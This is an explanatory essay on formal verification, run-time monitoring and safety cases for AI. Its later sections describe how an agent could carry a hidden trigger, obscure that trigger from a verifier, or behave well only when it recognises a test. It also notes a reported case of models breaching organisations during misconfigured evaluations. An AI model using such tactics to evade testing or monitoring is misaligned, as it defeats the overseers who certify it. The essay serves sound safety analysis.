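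A mistake can make one of a proof's assumptions false, and the proof then does not apply. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. A proof that assumed the models were isolated would not have applied to those evaluations.

### Moving the difficulty into the model

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it to be part of a wider portfolio, but he makes three objections. The first is that the networks are too large. Even a small language model has billions of weights, far more than verifiers can handle. Proofs that treat the model's rounded numbers as exact also may not apply to it. Omohundro largely agrees about transformers, so he proposes gatekeepers, which do not require a proof about the network itself.

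The next objection, from Hatfield-Dodds, applies to the whole guaranteed-safe framework. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model is accurate enough. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. The sceptic in the exchange about MuZero also worried about assumptions that are hard to formalise, especially assumptions about people.

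A proof cannot show that its own world model is correct, as this objection says, but moving the difficulty into the model can still help. Critics can challenge specific statements in a written model, and different teams can reuse the parts that withstand criticism. Ammann's programme also plans *run-time monitoring*, which compares sensor readings with what the model allows. If the drone's model limits gusts to 1 metre per second and a sensor records one of 1.6, the monitor can warn that the proof no longer applies and switch to a safe mode, if there is one. The warning may come too late when a single violation does irreversible harm.

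Hatfield-Dodds's last objection is to proposals that would replace general AI with verified tools that AI helps to write. He supports building such tools, but does not think explicit programs will match machine learning at the tasks where it is strongest. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves note that learned translators, image generators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to program. If verified tools were much worse, companies would have a strong competitive reason to keep using neural networks.

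He also thinks a world with only tools would be unstable, because a user could turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop. The user would ask the tool for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, then run the tool again after each action.

Omohundro replies that a powerful AI can solve any problem people want solved by taking a formal statement of it and returning a solution with a proof. This approach suits tasks such as writing a sorting program, where people can state exactly what counts as correct. The claim is less convincing for translating a poem or comforting a patient, because nobody can formally state everything that makes the result good. Omohundro accepts that people can easily turn tools into agents, and sees this as a reason to put gatekeepers around important equipment.

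### What undecidability rules out

Some people argue that proofs about general AI are mathematically impossible. They usually cite Rice's theorem, which shows that no verifier can be both sound and complete for programs in general.

A valve in a chemical plant shows why. Suppose a verifier could tell, for any program, whether it ever opens the valve. Take any program P that cannot open the valve itself, and build a new one:

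1. Run P.
2. If P finishes, open the valve.

The new program opens the valve if and only if P finishes. The verifier could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to superintelligence in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, arguing that no procedure can always determine whether an AI will harm people. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) notes in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* that many summaries took the paper to show that complex AI systems cannot be designed without unintended consequences. CSER disputes this reading, which would count against the whole field of formal verification if it were true.

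Rice's theorem does not imply this. It rules out one method that decides every program, but not a proof about one particular program. A program with no command for opening the valve never opens it, and the proof takes one line. Engineers can even prove something useful about a system that contains a program they do not understand:

1. Run the unknown program for at most a million steps, with no access to the valve.
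2. Read the request it leaves behind.
3. Open the valve only if the request asks for this and the pressure is below the limit.

This system never opens the valve at or above the pressure limit, whatever the unknown program computes. It is a simple shield, and its guarantee holds only if the pressure sensor is accurate and the program has no other way to control the valve. Omohundro likewise argues that, for software in general, engineers do not need to verify arbitrary programs if they design their own so that people can prove things about them.

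If a general AI can write and run any program, undecidability still means that no method can predict everything it will do in every case. A guarantee then has to come from limits that hold whatever the AI computes, such as the check on the valve. Someone has to choose those limits and show that they prevent the harm, which again requires a specification and an environment model.

Omohundro sometimes errs in the other direction and overstates what can be proved. In one comment he says that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, every safety property a system really has must have a formal proof. The theorem covers only statements that are true in every mathematical structure satisfying the chosen axioms, as he says more carefully elsewhere. A statement can be true of ordinary numbers and programs but false in another structure that satisfies the axioms, in which case it can't be proved from them.

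For example, a program could search through all possible proofs for a contradiction in standard mathematics and open the valve only if it found one. If standard mathematics is consistent, the valve will stay shut forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, standard mathematics cannot prove that it will. A sensible engineer would not build a valve controller this way, so the exception matters little in practice. But it means that the lack of a proof is not by itself evidence of danger.

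### Agents that change and agents that recognise tests

More recent impossibility arguments concern AI systems that keep changing after they are certified. According to these arguments, a verifier with a limited number of tests and limited time and vocabulary for describing behaviour can approve every version of an agent even though the agent is never safe.

For example, a verifier could draw on an endless list of test situations, checking version 1 on the first situation, version 2 on the first two, and so on. If each version misbehaves only in the first situation it wasn't tested on (version 1 in situation 2, version 2 in situation 3, and so on), then every version passes all its tests despite being unsafe.

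The example defeats verifiers that approve an agent because they have found no fault. A sound verifier would approve none of these versions, because none is safe, but it will also reject some safe agents because it cannot find a proof. A developer could then require each new version to come with a proof before it replaces the old one. These arguments show that no limited procedure can approve all safe agents and only those, but developers could still use only agents whose safety someone can prove. Even a sound verifier will not detect when the world changes so that the model no longer fits.

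Behavioural tests are also limited because they cannot distinguish a safe agent from an unsafe one if both act identically in every test. Suppose an agent behaves well unless its input contains a secret 128-bit code. A trillion random tests would have a chance of about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ of including the code. An agent could also pass without such a code by recognising the style of a test and behaving well only then.

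Access to the agent's program may help, because a verifier might find the part that looks for the code. But the agent could store only a scrambled version of the code, made with a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The verifier could then fail both to find the code and to prove that none exists. It would return "no answer", and a cautious developer would reject the agent, whereas behavioural tests alone would show a perfect score.

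These results favour proof over testing, but only where a proof is feasible. A proof is not currently feasible for a large language model, so a rule that required a complete proof for every system would exclude all of today's leading models.

### What developers rely on instead

Developers of general AI therefore rely mainly on evidence from tests. They measure whether a model can help with dangerous tasks, hire people to try to make it misbehave, and watch how it acts in use. Like match results in Go, this evidence covers only the situations and attackers that the testers thought of. Developers also limit who can use a model's riskiest abilities.

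A *safety case* organises such evidence into an argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where regulators expect the operator to make the case. In a 2024 paper on AI safety cases, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four types:

- **Inability:** the AI is not capable of causing the harm.
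- **Control:** the AI might be capable of it, but outside safeguards would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the AI would behave well even though it could cause the harm.
- **Deference:** people can rely on the judgement of AI advisers who say the system is safe, because those advisers have earned trust.

An inability argument weakens as models improve, and developers have to repeat the tests for each new model. Proofs are best suited to control arguments, because a safeguard can be far simpler than the AI it restrains.

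A safety case for the claim that an AI cannot send secret data out of a laboratory might combine several kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The isolation software blocks every outside connection | Machine-checked proof |
| The real computers match the configuration in the proof | Inspection and monitoring |
| The AI cannot persuade a member of staff to carry the data out | Staff training and tests with people |
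| Nobody has overlooked another route | Review by independent experts |

The proof makes the first claim very reliable, so reviewers can spend their time on the other three. But the conclusion can be no more certain than the least certain claim it needs. If each claim had a 1% chance of being false and these chances were independent, the case would have about a 4% chance of failing. Making the first claim certain would reduce that only to about 3%.

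Although digital logic has exact rules, chip designers still use formal verification on smaller parts and random simulation on the larger design, according to a hardware engineer who commented on Dickson's post. One proof that a circuit divides numbers correctly took 7.5 hours of computing. The engineer expects testing to remain the main method for advanced AI too. Omohundro thinks AI could eventually prove whole chips correct by formalising the arguments engineers have in their heads. Until then, he expects people to combine proven components in unproven ways, and he warns that every unproven part is a potential vulnerability.
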